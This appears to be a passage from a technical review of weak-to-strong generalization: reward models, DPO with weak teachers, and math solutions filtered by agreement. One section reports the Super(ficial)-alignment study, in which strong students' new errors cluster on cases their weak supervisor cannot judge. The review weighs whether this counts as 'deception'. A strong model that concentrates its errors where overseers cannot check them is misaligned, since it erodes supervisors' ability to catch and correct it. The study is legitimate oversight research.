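For an answer *y* with |*y*| tokens, the drift and the full training loss on a pair (*a*, *b*) are

$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{d\,|y|}\sum_{t \in y} \big\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{frozen}} \big\rVert^2, \qquad L = L_{\text{weak}} + \lambda\big(D(x,a) + D(x,b)\big)$$

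The extra pass through the frozen copy added about 14% to training time in a representative run. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 benefited most, with its lead over its teacher on Anthropic Helpful rising from 1.5 to 8.2 points. Le and colleagues count ANCHOR as best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. They count the out-of-distribution gain and the net transfer score separately, but the two are identical whenever a student hasn't lost accuracy on its source dataset. No ANCHOR student lost accuracy there, so the total includes many of ANCHOR's wins twice.

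Several checks support the idea that preserving features helps. The researchers froze the trained Llama students and fitted a linear probe to their hidden states using true HelpSteer3 labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the probe scored 60.0% for the ANCHOR student and 55.1% for the naive student. They also tried two cruder ways of limiting change in the same model. Early stopping raised the gain on Anthropic Helpful to 3.8 points, and penalizing weight changes raised it to 4.2, about half of ANCHOR's gain. However, the weight penalty did slightly better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback.

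The smallest of the three penalty strengths they tried, λ = 10⁻⁴, was best or tied for best in all nine comparisons, so an even weaker penalty might do better. The students also needed to drift somewhat from the pretrained model, since the best checkpoint was not the one closest to it. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which a student can learn the feature one task needs and keep its pretrained features for other tasks.

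Le and colleagues don't claim to have shown that drift is the only cause of poor transfer, because their datasets differ in prompts, answer styles and labeling rules all at once.

ANCHOR's average gain on the source datasets slightly exceeds the ceiling's, but the comparison is uneven because the paper reports one ceiling for all methods. Anchoring might well improve a model trained on true labels too. When Burns and colleagues tested generative finetuning, they gave the ceiling the same extra training as the student. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) used a related method to preserve ordinary reward models' ability to generate text while they learned to score answers, and the models' accuracy on unfamiliar data improved markedly.

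### A transfer that still fails

The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR scored 0.3 points higher than its teacher on HelpSteer3 and 4.7 points higher on UltraFeedback. On Anthropic Helpful, it scored 56.8%, compared with 59.4% for its much smaller teacher. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applies to did not fix this shortfall.

The 8B Qwen model also scored below the 1.7B teacher when trained on HelpSteer3's true labels (58.4%), so better labels would not have fixed the problem. The SEAM student lost 11.6 points on HelpSteer3 but reached 67.6% on Anthropic Helpful without any training on it, which shows that the model could do better on this dataset. The most likely explanation is that HelpSteer3's labels favor something that Anthropic Helpful's raters did not care about, and that a more capable student learns it more thoroughly.

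Le and colleagues also tested Llama reward models on a task closer to real use, choosing the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts, where chance is 25%. On average, ANCHOR models chose correctly 2.2 percentage points more often than naive ones. The ANCHOR models trained on HelpSteer3 or Anthropic Helpful were right 45 to 49% of the time, and the one trained on UltraFeedback was right 55% of the time. Choosing among four existing answers gives far less opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors than reinforcement learning does.

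### Teachers that label unfamiliar data

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* examines an earlier shift, between the data used to train the weak supervisors and the data they label for the student. The supervisors are like a radiologist who has to read scans from an unfamiliar machine. The student's training and test data match.

In the preference experiment, three reward models built on Qwen2.5 0.5B learned from comparisons of helpfulness, then labeled which of two answers was more harmless. A Qwen2.5 7B model learned from these labels through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO adjusts a chat model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, so the student needs no reward model of its own. On 1,000 harmlessness test examples, GPT-4o judged whether the model's answer after DPO was more harmless than its answer before. The share of wins replaces accuracy in the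 PGR calculation.

The paper's own method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each teacher. The student first trains on the examples where all three teachers agree, with the teachers weighted equally. Training then alternates between updating the student and updating the teachers' weights, which always add up to 1. Ordinary DPO scales the terms for the chosen and rejected answers by the same constant, whereas RAVEN scales each term by the teachers' weighted probability that its answer is the better one. The weights therefore affect the loss, so training can adjust them.

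| Supervision | Win rate | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness teachers, naive | 61.4% | 0.22 |
| Helpfulness teachers, RAVEN | 64.0% | 0.59 |
| Harmlessness teachers, naive | 61.5% | 0.23 |
| Harmlessness teachers, RAVEN | 63.6% | 0.53 |

The weak models' win rate was 59.8% and the ceiling's was 67.0%. Under naive training, unfamiliar teachers did almost no harm. But when the models classified the sentiment of Amazon reviews, naive PGR fell from 0.53 to 0.30 for one Qwen pair and from 0.31 to 0.11 for a Llama pair.

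The preference result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. The shifted condition had three times as much finetuning data, which may have hidden some of the damage from the shift. The paper also lists the same weak and ceiling win rates for both conditions, although the teachers and the amount of data differed, so these baselines may be wrong for at least one of the two PGRs. With 1,000 test examples, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is roughly the whole gain from naive training. RAVEN's lead of 4.2 points over the weak models is harder to explain by chance.

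The methods ranked similarly under a larger shift, in which teachers trained on comparisons of summaries had to label which of two chat replies sounded more human. Naive training recovered 0.41 of the gap, and RAVEN recovered 0.50.

RAVEN has no true labels to check the teachers against, so it gives more weight to those whose labels best match the student's predictions. In the image experiments, these were usually the most accurate teachers. This works when the teachers make different mistakes. The three reward models here differed only in their random seeds, so an error they all learned from the helpfulness data would pass to the student however RAVEN weighted them.

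## Training chat models on a weaker model's preferences

A chat model has to write its own answers, while a reward model only chooses between existing ones, so success has to be judged differently. A model with 7 billion parameters usually writes better answers than one with 3 billion before any weak supervision, so a student that outperforms its teacher after training may already have done so before. Comparing the student with the same strong model before weak training and with the strong ceiling is more useful, although not every study includes a strong ceiling.

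### Where the weak signal enters DPO

Most of this work uses DPO. Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model in training writes answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) the probability under a frozen copy from before training. For a chosen answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

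This is the Bradley–Terry penalty for reward models, with β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>), called the implicit reward, in place of the reward. The implicit reward is positive if training has made an answer more likely. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. Their implicit rewards are then 0.07 and −0.07, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63.

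A weak model can choose which of two existing answers is the preferred one, *y*⁺. It can also write *y*⁺ for the student to imitate, either alone or paired with a rejected answer. Alternatively, the weak model can first be trained with DPO, and its implicit reward then becomes the student's training signal. The weak model can compute this reward even for answers far better than any it could write.

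### Weak labels on answer pairs

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used OPT-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, as the supervisor. They trained it on human labels for part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then used it to label the rest. They trained students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on these labels with DPO, and trained copies of the same students on the human labels for the same pairs.

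A separate reward model graded the students' answers. The 1.3B student averaged 4.84 with weak labels and 4.63 with human labels, compared with about 2.2 before finetuning. Over five other random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67. This 0.14 lead is smaller than its standard error, which is roughly 0.23 given the variances Tao and Li report. GPT-4 also compared the two kinds of student on 100 prompts and preferred each about half the time. These results are more consistent with the two kinds of label performing equally well than with weak labels performing better.

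Even a tie is surprising, because the weak model agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. To find out why its errors did so little harm, Tao and Li trained a student only on pairs where the weak model's labels differed from the human labels, and it still scored 4.01. A student trained on a random set of pairs with the human labels reversed scored 1.53, worse than with no training. The weak model had mostly disagreed with people about answers of similar quality, and in 44.3% of those disagreements the reward model scored the weak model's choice higher.

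Tao and Li conclude that accuracy on human preference labels, the measure Burns and colleagues used, is a questionable predictor of how well a chat model will write. But their results also cast some doubt on their own measure, a reward model's scores. Labels from OPT-1.3B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 trained the 1.3B student about as well as labels from the much weaker OPT-125M. The student may be too small to benefit from better labels, or the reward model may be unable to detect the benefit.

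In a follow-up, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) multiply the loss on each pair by the weak model's confidence. The weight is 0 when the weak model scores the two answers equally, 0.46 when the scores differ by one point, and 0.91 when they differ by three. When the weak model was trained on human labels for only 20% of the data, the student did better than one trained by ordinary DPO on all the human labels. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that discarding low-confidence labels helps when the weak labels are poor.

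The evidence is thin, however. Each result comes from a single run and is a win rate, meaning how often a reward model scores the trained model's answer above its starting model's. The starting models had already learned from answers that either people or the weak model chose, so the win rates may not share a baseline.

### Answers that exaggerate what the teacher learned

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) introduces ConG, a method for generating the student's training answers with the weak model. The weak models were 3B versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, and the students were Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. All four were already chat models.

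ConG relies on contrastive decoding, which compares the weak model after DPO with the same model before it. Each candidate for the next token gets the score

$$(1-\alpha)\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}} + \alpha \log p_{\text{after}}$$

Suppose that after DPO the weak model gives one word a probability of 50% and another 30%, and that before DPO it gave them 50% and 10%. Ordinary decoding would pick the first word. With α = 0.5, the scores are −0.35 and −0.05, so contrastive decoding picks the word whose probability DPO had tripled. To avoid nonsense, the method ignores any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. The full procedure has four steps:

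1. Train the weak model with DPO and keep a copy from before.
2. Use contrastive decoding to write one answer to each prompt.
3. Finetune the strong model to imitate these answers.
4. Have the strong model write its own answer to each prompt, then run DPO with the contrastive answer as the chosen one and the strong model's answer as the rejected one.

In the last step, nobody checks whether the weak model's answer is better. The argument for ranking contrastive answers higher is that they have a higher implicit reward on average, but that reward also comes from the weak model.

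The tests were AlpacaEval 2, with about 805 varied prompts, and Arena-Hard, with 500 harder ones. A GPT-4 model compared each answer with one from a fixed GPT-4 baseline. Each benchmark has a raw win rate and one adjusted for answer length or style, and the table gives the average of all four rates in percent.

| Model | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher before DPO | 22.8 | 21.8 |
| Weak teacher after DPO | 37.8 | 31.3 |
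| Strong model before weak training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Student imitating the teacher's answers from before DPO | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Student imitating the teacher's answers from after DPO | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Student trained on weak labels for answer pairs | 43.5 | 32.6 |
| Student imitating contrastive answers | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Student after all of ConG | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Imitating the weak teacher's answers worked poorly. The Qwen student trained on the earlier answers lost almost 12 points and ended up close to the teacher's level, while training on the later answers left both students about where they started. Training on weak labels with Tao and Li's method worked better, perhaps because a weak model can recognize a good answer more easily than it can write one. Contrastive answers worked better still, even though the weak model wrote them.

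ConG also worked when the teacher came from the other model family, and its gains were larger when the teacher was closer in size to the student. It changed scores on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning by less than a point.

The weak teachers got their preferences from an 8B reward model, which was not itself a weak supervisor. Each teacher wrote five answers per prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst for DPO. This matches the OpenAI design, but the natural ceiling would be a strong model trained on its own answers, ranked by the same reward model. The paper reports no such run, so readers can't calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR) or tell whether going through a weak model reduced performance.

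### Transferring the change itself

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, do without answers from the weak model. Their method, WSPO, takes existing answers and trains the strong model to change its probabilities in the same direction as the weak model did:

$$\log\frac{\pi^{\text{strong}}(y|x)}{\pi^{\text{strong}}_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{\pi^{\text{weak}}(y|x)}{\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

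DPO raised the Arena-Hard win rate of a 1.5B Qwen2 chat model from 2.4% to 4.0%. Training the 7B version with WSPO, which uses the change DPO made to the smaller model, raised its win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%. DPO on the original preference data left the 7B model at 39.3%. Zhu and colleagues describe the WSPO result as amplification but do not settle what causes it.

Part of the gain comes from the scaling factor γ. The chat experiments used γ = 0.1, which trains the strong model to change ten times as much as the weak one. When the training signal was a 7B model's own change under DPO, the model reached 10.9% with γ = 1, close to DPO's 11.2%, and 15.3% with γ = 0.1. But a 1.5B teacher's change took the same 7B model to 27.7%, so scaling can't explain the whole gain.

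A strong model can improve even when its teacher's benchmark score falls. DPO lowered the Arena-Hard score of a 1B Llama model from 12.6% to 11.2%, but WSPO used the change DPO made to that model to raise an 8B model's score from 48.3% to 57.2%. DPO may have taught the small model a way of answering that judges like only when the content is also good.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* includes a rerun of WSPO in which the Qwen student's score fell from 35.2 to 25.6. The rerun weakened the method by replacing the outside answers with the weak model's own, which the researchers expected to lower performance.

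In one test, Zhu and colleagues rewarded summaries only for falling within a set length range, which a simple rule can check without a judge. The 7B student they trained with WSPO did about as well as a 7B model trained directly on that reward with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that a weak model can pass on a simple preference, though length is much easier to learn than helpfulness.

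### What model judges reward

Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, whatever their quality, and can also favor features such as heavy formatting. AlpacaEval 2 therefore reports a win rate adjusted for length, and Arena-Hard reports one adjusted for style. The adjustments make a large difference to some of ConG's gains over the untrained strong model:

| Student and benchmark | Raw gain, in points | Adjusted gain, in points |
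|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 21.7 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard | 21.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 13.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 18.1 | 18.9 |

Adjusting for length removes about half of the Qwen student's gain on AlpacaEval 2. The student still beats its teacher by 13.6 points on the adjusted measure, but the untrained 7B model was already 2.9 points ahead.

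Two examples show why the judgments are hard to interpret. When asked who wears short shorts, the original Llama model gave a one-line joke, and the ConG student wrote two lists covering athletes, teenagers and people in warm climates. When asked what Kevlar is made of, the original Qwen model named an ingredient of nylon. The ConG student named the right chemicals, in a longer answer with numbered headings. A judge could prefer the student's Kevlar answer for its accuracy or its layout, and the adjustments can only estimate how much each contributed.

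With GPT-5 as the judge, the ConG students still led the untrained models by 17.3 and 15.4 points on average, which gives some reassurance that the gains don't depend on the choice of judge. The paper also reports a "10% human evaluation" that gives the same ranking, but it doesn't explain how many answers people rated. All eight Qwen models average 2 to 4 points higher in that evaluation than under GPT-4. This is closer agreement than a small human sample would normally produce, so model judgments may make up most of the score.

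Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as their judge and checked its results with Qwen2.5 72B, which also showed a gain of about 10 points. But two language models can share a bias. WSPO's preference data was UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, so the student may partly have learned to write answers that such models rate highly. Reward models are no safer as graders, since Le and colleagues found that they can lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar answers.

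### Students that learn from their own answers

Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024) also had people grade the answers in *MACPO*. Their student was Llama 2 70B, and its three teachers had 7 to 8 billion parameters each. In each round, the teachers answer a set of questions, and the student is trained to prefer the answer it predicts best over one from a copy of itself that the researchers trained to behave badly. The teachers then learn from the student's answers in the same way, so both improve.

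A reward model gave the student an average score of 67.9 after three rounds, compared with 49.4 for naive finetuning and 49.1 for the confidence loss. Human raters found the student's answers more helpful than those of the confidence-loss student in 91% of comparisons and less helpful in 3%, so the advantage is unlikely to be an artifact of model judges. However, these comparisons only rank the training methods and don't measure how close the student came to one trained on good answers.

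The student needed answers from other models. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the teachers' answers with the student's own, the student's performance fell from the second round on. With one teacher, it started to fall after the second round, while with three teachers it kept improving through the third round.

*Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025) reports a similar decline on tasks with known answers, which need no judge. The experiments used models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and eight datasets covering abilities such as mathematics, planning and fact-checking. Students beat their weak teachers on average, and learning all eight abilities together worked about as well as learning them separately. Weakening the training data for one ability had little effect on the others.

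Zhou and colleagues then had the trained student relabel the data and trained a second student on the new labels. The second student gave fewer correct answers than the first. Mixing the two sets of labels helped, but the weak labels alone were still best. EleutherAI had also tried relabeling, without consistent gains.

They attribute this to overconfidence. The first student had rejected some of the weak model's correct labels, and training on its own answers reinforced those mistakes and made the data less varied. A simpler explanation also fits the results, which is that a student's own labels contain no new information about the task. When ConG used the same 3B Qwen model as both the weak and the strong model, its average score rose from 22.8 to 45.5, but those training answers did contain new information because DPO on the reward model's rankings had shaped them.

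### Errors where the supervisor is unsure

An average score can also hide where a student fails. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen et al., 2024) tested whether students behave well on cases their supervisor understands and worse on cases it doesn't. A weak model taught a stronger one to prefer harmless answers while a second objective conflicted with that goal. In one version, the researchers rewarded the student for choosing the harmful answer whenever it already favored that answer. In a more realistic version, the student also trained on 4,000 comparisons of helpfulness.

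They compared each student with one that had learned only harmlessness, and counted the pairs that the second objective had turned from right to wrong. They treated a model as knowing a pair if, after training on true labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. Their "deception score" is

$$\text{DS} = \frac{\text{new errors on pairs the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't}}{\text{all new errors}}$$

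With GPT-2 and OPT reward models, the scores were mostly around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 model was the supervisor. The score rose as the gap between the models grew. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with DPO and a related preference method, including with Llama 3 models of up to 70B parameters.

"Deception" is too strong a word for this result. Some new errors would fall among these pairs even if errors were spread at random, and a more capable student correctly judges more pairs that its supervisor doesn't. Yang and colleagues checked this with one supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the share of such pairs. But the result could also arise without deceit, because the supervisor's labels on these pairs are uncertain or wrong and so do less to keep the student's answers correct when another objective favors incorrect ones.

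The researchers also compared students trained only on weak harmlessness labels with models trained on true labels, but they acknowledge that this comparison can't separate deception from the effect of bad labels. All the scores come from choices between existing answers, so the experiment doesn't show a chat model writing harmful answers that its supervisor can't recognize.

The result matters even if the student has no hidden motive, because a supervisor checking the student's work would be least likely to notice these errors. Training only on labels that were both correct and confident did not reduce the problem. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model lowered the score, but many of the new errors were still on pairs the original supervisor did not know.

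## Learning mathematics from a weaker model's solutions

A solution to a mathematics problem is free text, like a chat answer, but a program can check the final answer, so grading doesn't require a judge who might favor longer or better formatted text. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, tested whether a strong model can learn to solve problems from a weaker model's worked solutions. Their student was Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, so the scores are dated. The control runs are still useful because they show how much the student's performance depended on its teacher.

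The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The teachers were Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. As in OpenAI's design, each teacher trained on correct solutions to half of the training questions, then wrote its own solutions to the other half, which had 7,000 questions for GSM8K and 6,000 for MATH.

### Copying every solution

After naive finetuning on Gemma's solutions, the student scored 10.0% on MATH, below its teacher's 11.6%. The strong ceiling was about 17.8%, so PGR was −0.26. The shortfall is only eight of the 500 test questions and could be chance, but naive finetuning also had a low PGR elsewhere, at 0.10 and 0.19 with the other two teachers on MATH and between 0.08 and 0.22 on GSM8K.

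Gemma solves about a quarter of GSM8K questions, so roughly three quarters of the solutions the student trained on were wrong. The confidence loss doesn't easily fix this, because it needs a short list of possible answers.

### Keeping the answers two models share

The first stage of the remedy throws out most of the teacher's solutions:

1. Put four of the teacher's solutions in a prompt as examples, and have the untrained strong model solve every training question.
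2. Keep only the questions on which the teacher and the strong model reach the same final answer.
3. Finetune one copy of the strong model on the teacher's solutions to these questions, a second on the strong model's own solutions, and a third, the hybrid, on both.
4. Have the first two copies solve all the questions again, keep their matching answers, and train new copies on those.

On MATH, the researchers skipped the last step because the data was too poor. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent after one round, along with control runs that used no filtering or filtered by the correct answers.

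| Training data for the student | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the teacher's own score) | 25.2 | 33.8 | 59.5 |
| All the teacher's solutions | 29.0 | 42.4 | 61.3 |
| Teacher's solutions, where the models agree | 42.9 | 53.7 | 66.0 |
| All the strong model's prompted solutions | 58.6 | 59.1 | 62.3 |
| Strong model's solutions, where the models agree | 59.2 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
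| Strong model's solutions, correct ones only | 63.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 |

With Gemma as the teacher, the student trained on the strong model's own solutions scored highest after the second round, at 60.12%. The hybrid scored 56.03%. The ceiling was about 72%, so the best student's PGR was roughly 0.75.

### What prompting alone achieved

With no examples in its prompt, Llama 2 70B solved 12% of the GSM8K test questions, or 18% when told to think step by step. With four of Gemma's solutions in the prompt, it solved 56.48%, which is a PGR of 0.67 before any training.

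The best first-stage student scored 3.6 points higher than the prompted model, a gain of 48 of the 1,319 test questions, and the hybrid scored half a point lower. Yang, Ma and Liu report a gain of 31 points because they compare the best first-stage student with the naive student, and naive finetuning had cut the model's accuracy from 56% to 29%.

Gemma's answers also did little to separate the strong model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. Keeping only the solutions that agreed with Gemma's answers raised accuracy from 58.6% to 59.2%, or eight more test questions. The same filtering with the two better teachers added 2.6 and 3.1 points. Gemma's largest contribution was four examples of how to lay out a solution. The researchers picked these at random, without knowing whether they were correct.

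Choosing different prompt examples improved accuracy more than the first stage did. With a carefully selected set, prompting alone reached 64.06%, and finetuning on the agreed answers raised this only to 64.75%. The paper leaves open how to find such examples without knowing the correct answers.

This is strong evidence that training elicited abilities the student already had, but only weak evidence that the teacher taught it new ones. Before any fine-tuning, the student's performance was already two thirds of the way from the teacher's to the ceiling, and a reader who saw only the PGR would attribute that head start to the teacher.

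### Training on the teacher's mistakes

The second stage starts from the hybrid, which was less accurate than the best first-stage model but produced more varied solutions. Given ten attempts at each test question, it answered 85% of the questions correctly at least once, compared with 80% for the model trained only on its own solutions.

The hybrid solves each training question ten times. The researchers keep only the questions where at least six attempts give the same answer, and they treat that answer as correct. For each remaining question, they build a preference pair from the teacher's solution and one of the hybrid's attempts. If the teacher's answer matches the majority, its solution is chosen and an attempt with a different answer is rejected. Otherwise, the teacher's solution is rejected and an attempt with the majority answer is chosen.

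In one question, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The teacher left out the doubling and answered 15. Most of the student's attempts gave 25, so the teacher's solution became an example of what to avoid.

Training on these pairs with DPO raised the hybrid from 56.03% to 64.52%, 8 points above the prompted model, so the second stage helped more than the first. Some of the gain may only have undone the harm of mixing Gemma's solutions into the training data, since many of those solutions were wrong and DPO would have pushed the model away from them. The gain over the best first-stage model is 4.4 points.

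Here the teacher did give the student information it lacked. DPO with Llama 2 7B as the teacher raised the hybrid's accuracy from 62.6% to 66.2%. Accuracy was only 62.4% when both solutions in each pair came from the student. Such pairs only repeat the student's existing ranking, because the chosen answer is the one it already gives more often. Lyu and colleagues had found a similar result with chat answers.

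The second stage was less reliable on MATH. DPO lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points with all three teachers. ORPO, a related method that needs no frozen reference model, raised it by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or five to eleven questions.

A later experiment suggests that the choice of judge matters a lot. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used GSM8K solutions written by Gemma 2B to train Mistral 7B. A classifier built on Gemma 2B then chose between pairs of the student's answers. The student's accuracy fell from 35.9% after one round of DPO to 34.1% after four. In a variant that compared the student's answers with the teacher's original solutions, it fell from 36.3% to 34.8%. DPO worked when the comparisons relied on correct answers. The majority vote of a 70B model is probably a much better judge than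 a 2B classifier, which would explain why Yang, Ma and Liu saw gains.

Ye and colleagues got better results from the same weak judge by using it to improve the training data. Two copies of the student each train on half of the teacher's solutions and then solve the questions in the other half. The judge compares each new solution with the old one to help decide which to replace, up to 15% of the total, and a fresh student trains on the result. Accuracy rose from 36.5% after one round to 38.5% after three, then fell to 37.9%. Replacing solutions without consulting the judge made students worse, so even its poor comparisons were useful. The method also beat DPO when hurried human workers wrote and compared answers to everyday instructions.

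Tong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Language Model's Reasoning Abilities with Weak Supervision*, found a similar need to filter training data when teaching a model to solve puzzles. They finetuned Llama 2 13B on 6,400 puzzles with human explanations, then trained it to prefer its new answers to the original model's. Accuracy rose from 17.3% to 28.1% when the model first discarded pairs of answers in which the new one looked no better, but only to 18.3% when it kept every pair.

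### Ten questions on OlympicArena

Llama 3 70B already did so well on GSM8K and MATH with prompting alone that finetuning helped little or hurt. Yang, Ma and Liu therefore switched to OlympicArena, a much harder set of problems from several disciplines, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the teacher. The 6,020 training questions came without solutions, so they could not measure a strong ceiling or compute PGR.

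The teacher scored 11.82%, the naive student 12.46%, and the student after both stages 15.65%. On the 313 test questions, the last two scores correspond to 39 and 49 correct answers. This ten-question gain is 3.2 points, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The hybrid between the two stages scored the same as the teacher.

This is a better test than GSM8K in one respect. The strong student scored only 8.63% when prompted, so it did not start ahead of its teacher. But the teacher had already been trained for chat while the student was only pretrained, so they differed in training as well as size.

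### Why agreement is evidence

Two solvers working separately can agree by both being right or by making the same mistake. There is one right answer and there are many wrong ones, so the first is usually more likely. Suppose the teacher is right with probability *p* and the student with probability *q*, independently, and that two wrong answers coincide with probability *c*. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{pq}{pq + c(1-p)(1-q)}$$

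Suppose a teacher is right on 25% of questions, a student is right on 55%, and two wrong answers match 5% of the time. Both are right on 13.75% of questions. Both are wrong on 33.75%, and they give the same wrong answer on 5% of those, or 1.69% of all questions. They therefore agree on 15.44% of questions, so agreement with a teacher who is usually wrong raises confidence in the student's answer from 55% to 89% (13.75/15.44).

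The real figure was close to this, with 88.0% of the agreed answers correct when Gemma was the teacher on GSM8K. The reasoning behind them was less reliable, since GPT-4o found only 73 to 74% of the sampled solutions correct at every step.

Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right when both solvers usually fail. If they are right 10% and 12% of the time, and two wrong answers have the same 5% chance of matching, an agreed answer is right only 23% of the time. On MATH with Llama 2 7B as the teacher, 46% of agreed answers were right. The models probably did better than the formula predicts because problems that are easy for one tend to be easy for the other. Gemma and the strong model agreed on only 448 of 6,000 questions, and the researchers topped up the training set with questions on which the two models disagreed.

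### How shared errors defeat the filter

The 89% figure depends heavily on the assumption that wrong answers rarely coincide. Keeping the same two solvers and changing only *c* gives:

| Chance that two wrong answers coincide | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|
| 5% | 89% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 33% | 55% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 100% | 29% |

At 33%, agreement has no value, because the student was already right 55% of the time. Above that, an agreed answer is less trustworthy than an average one. The break-even point follows from writing the formula in terms of odds:

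$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree})} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{p}{c(1-p)}$$

A teacher's agreement counts in favor of an answer only if *c* is below *p*/(1 − *p*), which is one third for a teacher that is right a quarter of the time. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so agreement helps only if the teacher is right more than half the time.

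Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% by chance) and 42% on the other (13% by chance). Either rate would make the filter harmful in the example above. Free-form arithmetic leaves more room for different mistakes. If the models' successes were independent, the 88% accuracy on GSM8K would imply that they gave the same wrong answer only about 6% of the time when both were wrong.

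The rate also varies widely between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined four pairs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. In cases where at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2% and 47% of the time, depending on the pair.

A developer can't measure this rate without correct answers. Frequent agreement may mean that both models are good or that they make the same mistakes. Kim et al. and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* both found that more capable models make more similar errors, so the filter may get worse as models improve. The mistakes that pass the filter are also the ones the student already tends to make, and training on them makes them harder to remove.

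### Filtering favors easy questions

A filter can also use agreement between a weak model's attempts at the same question. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng et al., 2025) had Llama 3 8B Instruct solve each question ten times and kept the questions on which enough attempts matched. On GSM8K, this raised a Llama 3 70B student's accuracy from 75.20% under naive finetuning to 80.28%. The filter does not catch mistakes that the weak model makes every time.

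Stricter thresholds gave more accurate answers, but beyond some point they made the student worse because it could learn little from the questions that remained. On MATH, which rates difficulty from 1 to 5, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 as the threshold rose, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

Shi and colleagues therefore had the trained student answer the discarded questions, kept the answers on which its attempts mostly agreed, and retrained the original strong model on both sets. GSM8K accuracy rose to 81.50%. At one threshold, adding all of the student's new answers without this second filter lowered accuracy from 80.07% to 78.84%. The final PGR was 1.21, but the teacher and the ceiling were only about 5.6 points apart. The best threshold also varied between tasks, and the researchers had no automatic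 way to choose it.

*SwS* (2025) uses agreement between teacher and student to select new mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. The teacher, which is generally weaker than the student, supplies the reference answers. The method drops problems on which the two consistently disagree and keeps those where the student struggles but the teacher seems reliable. The student improved further after training on these problems.

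### Predicting what the student already knows

A strong model needs a weak model's labels only for questions it can't already answer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains a classifier to identify those questions. The strong model, Qwen 14B, first answers questions from ARC, a science dataset with known answers, and the classifier learns to predict which of its answers are right. On a new task, the strong model trains on its own answer if the classifier estimates at least about an 80% chance that the answer is right. Otherwise, it trains on the weak model's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

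The tests covered three yes-or-no tasks, where agreement with a weak teacher would be poor evidence. With GPT-2 as the teacher, the results in PGR were:

| Method | Science questions | Reading comprehension | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| Selective training | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Selective training did best on all three, though it recovered little on reading comprehension. It also had an advantage over the other methods because its classifier learned from correct answers to another dataset, whereas agreement filtering needs no correct answers.

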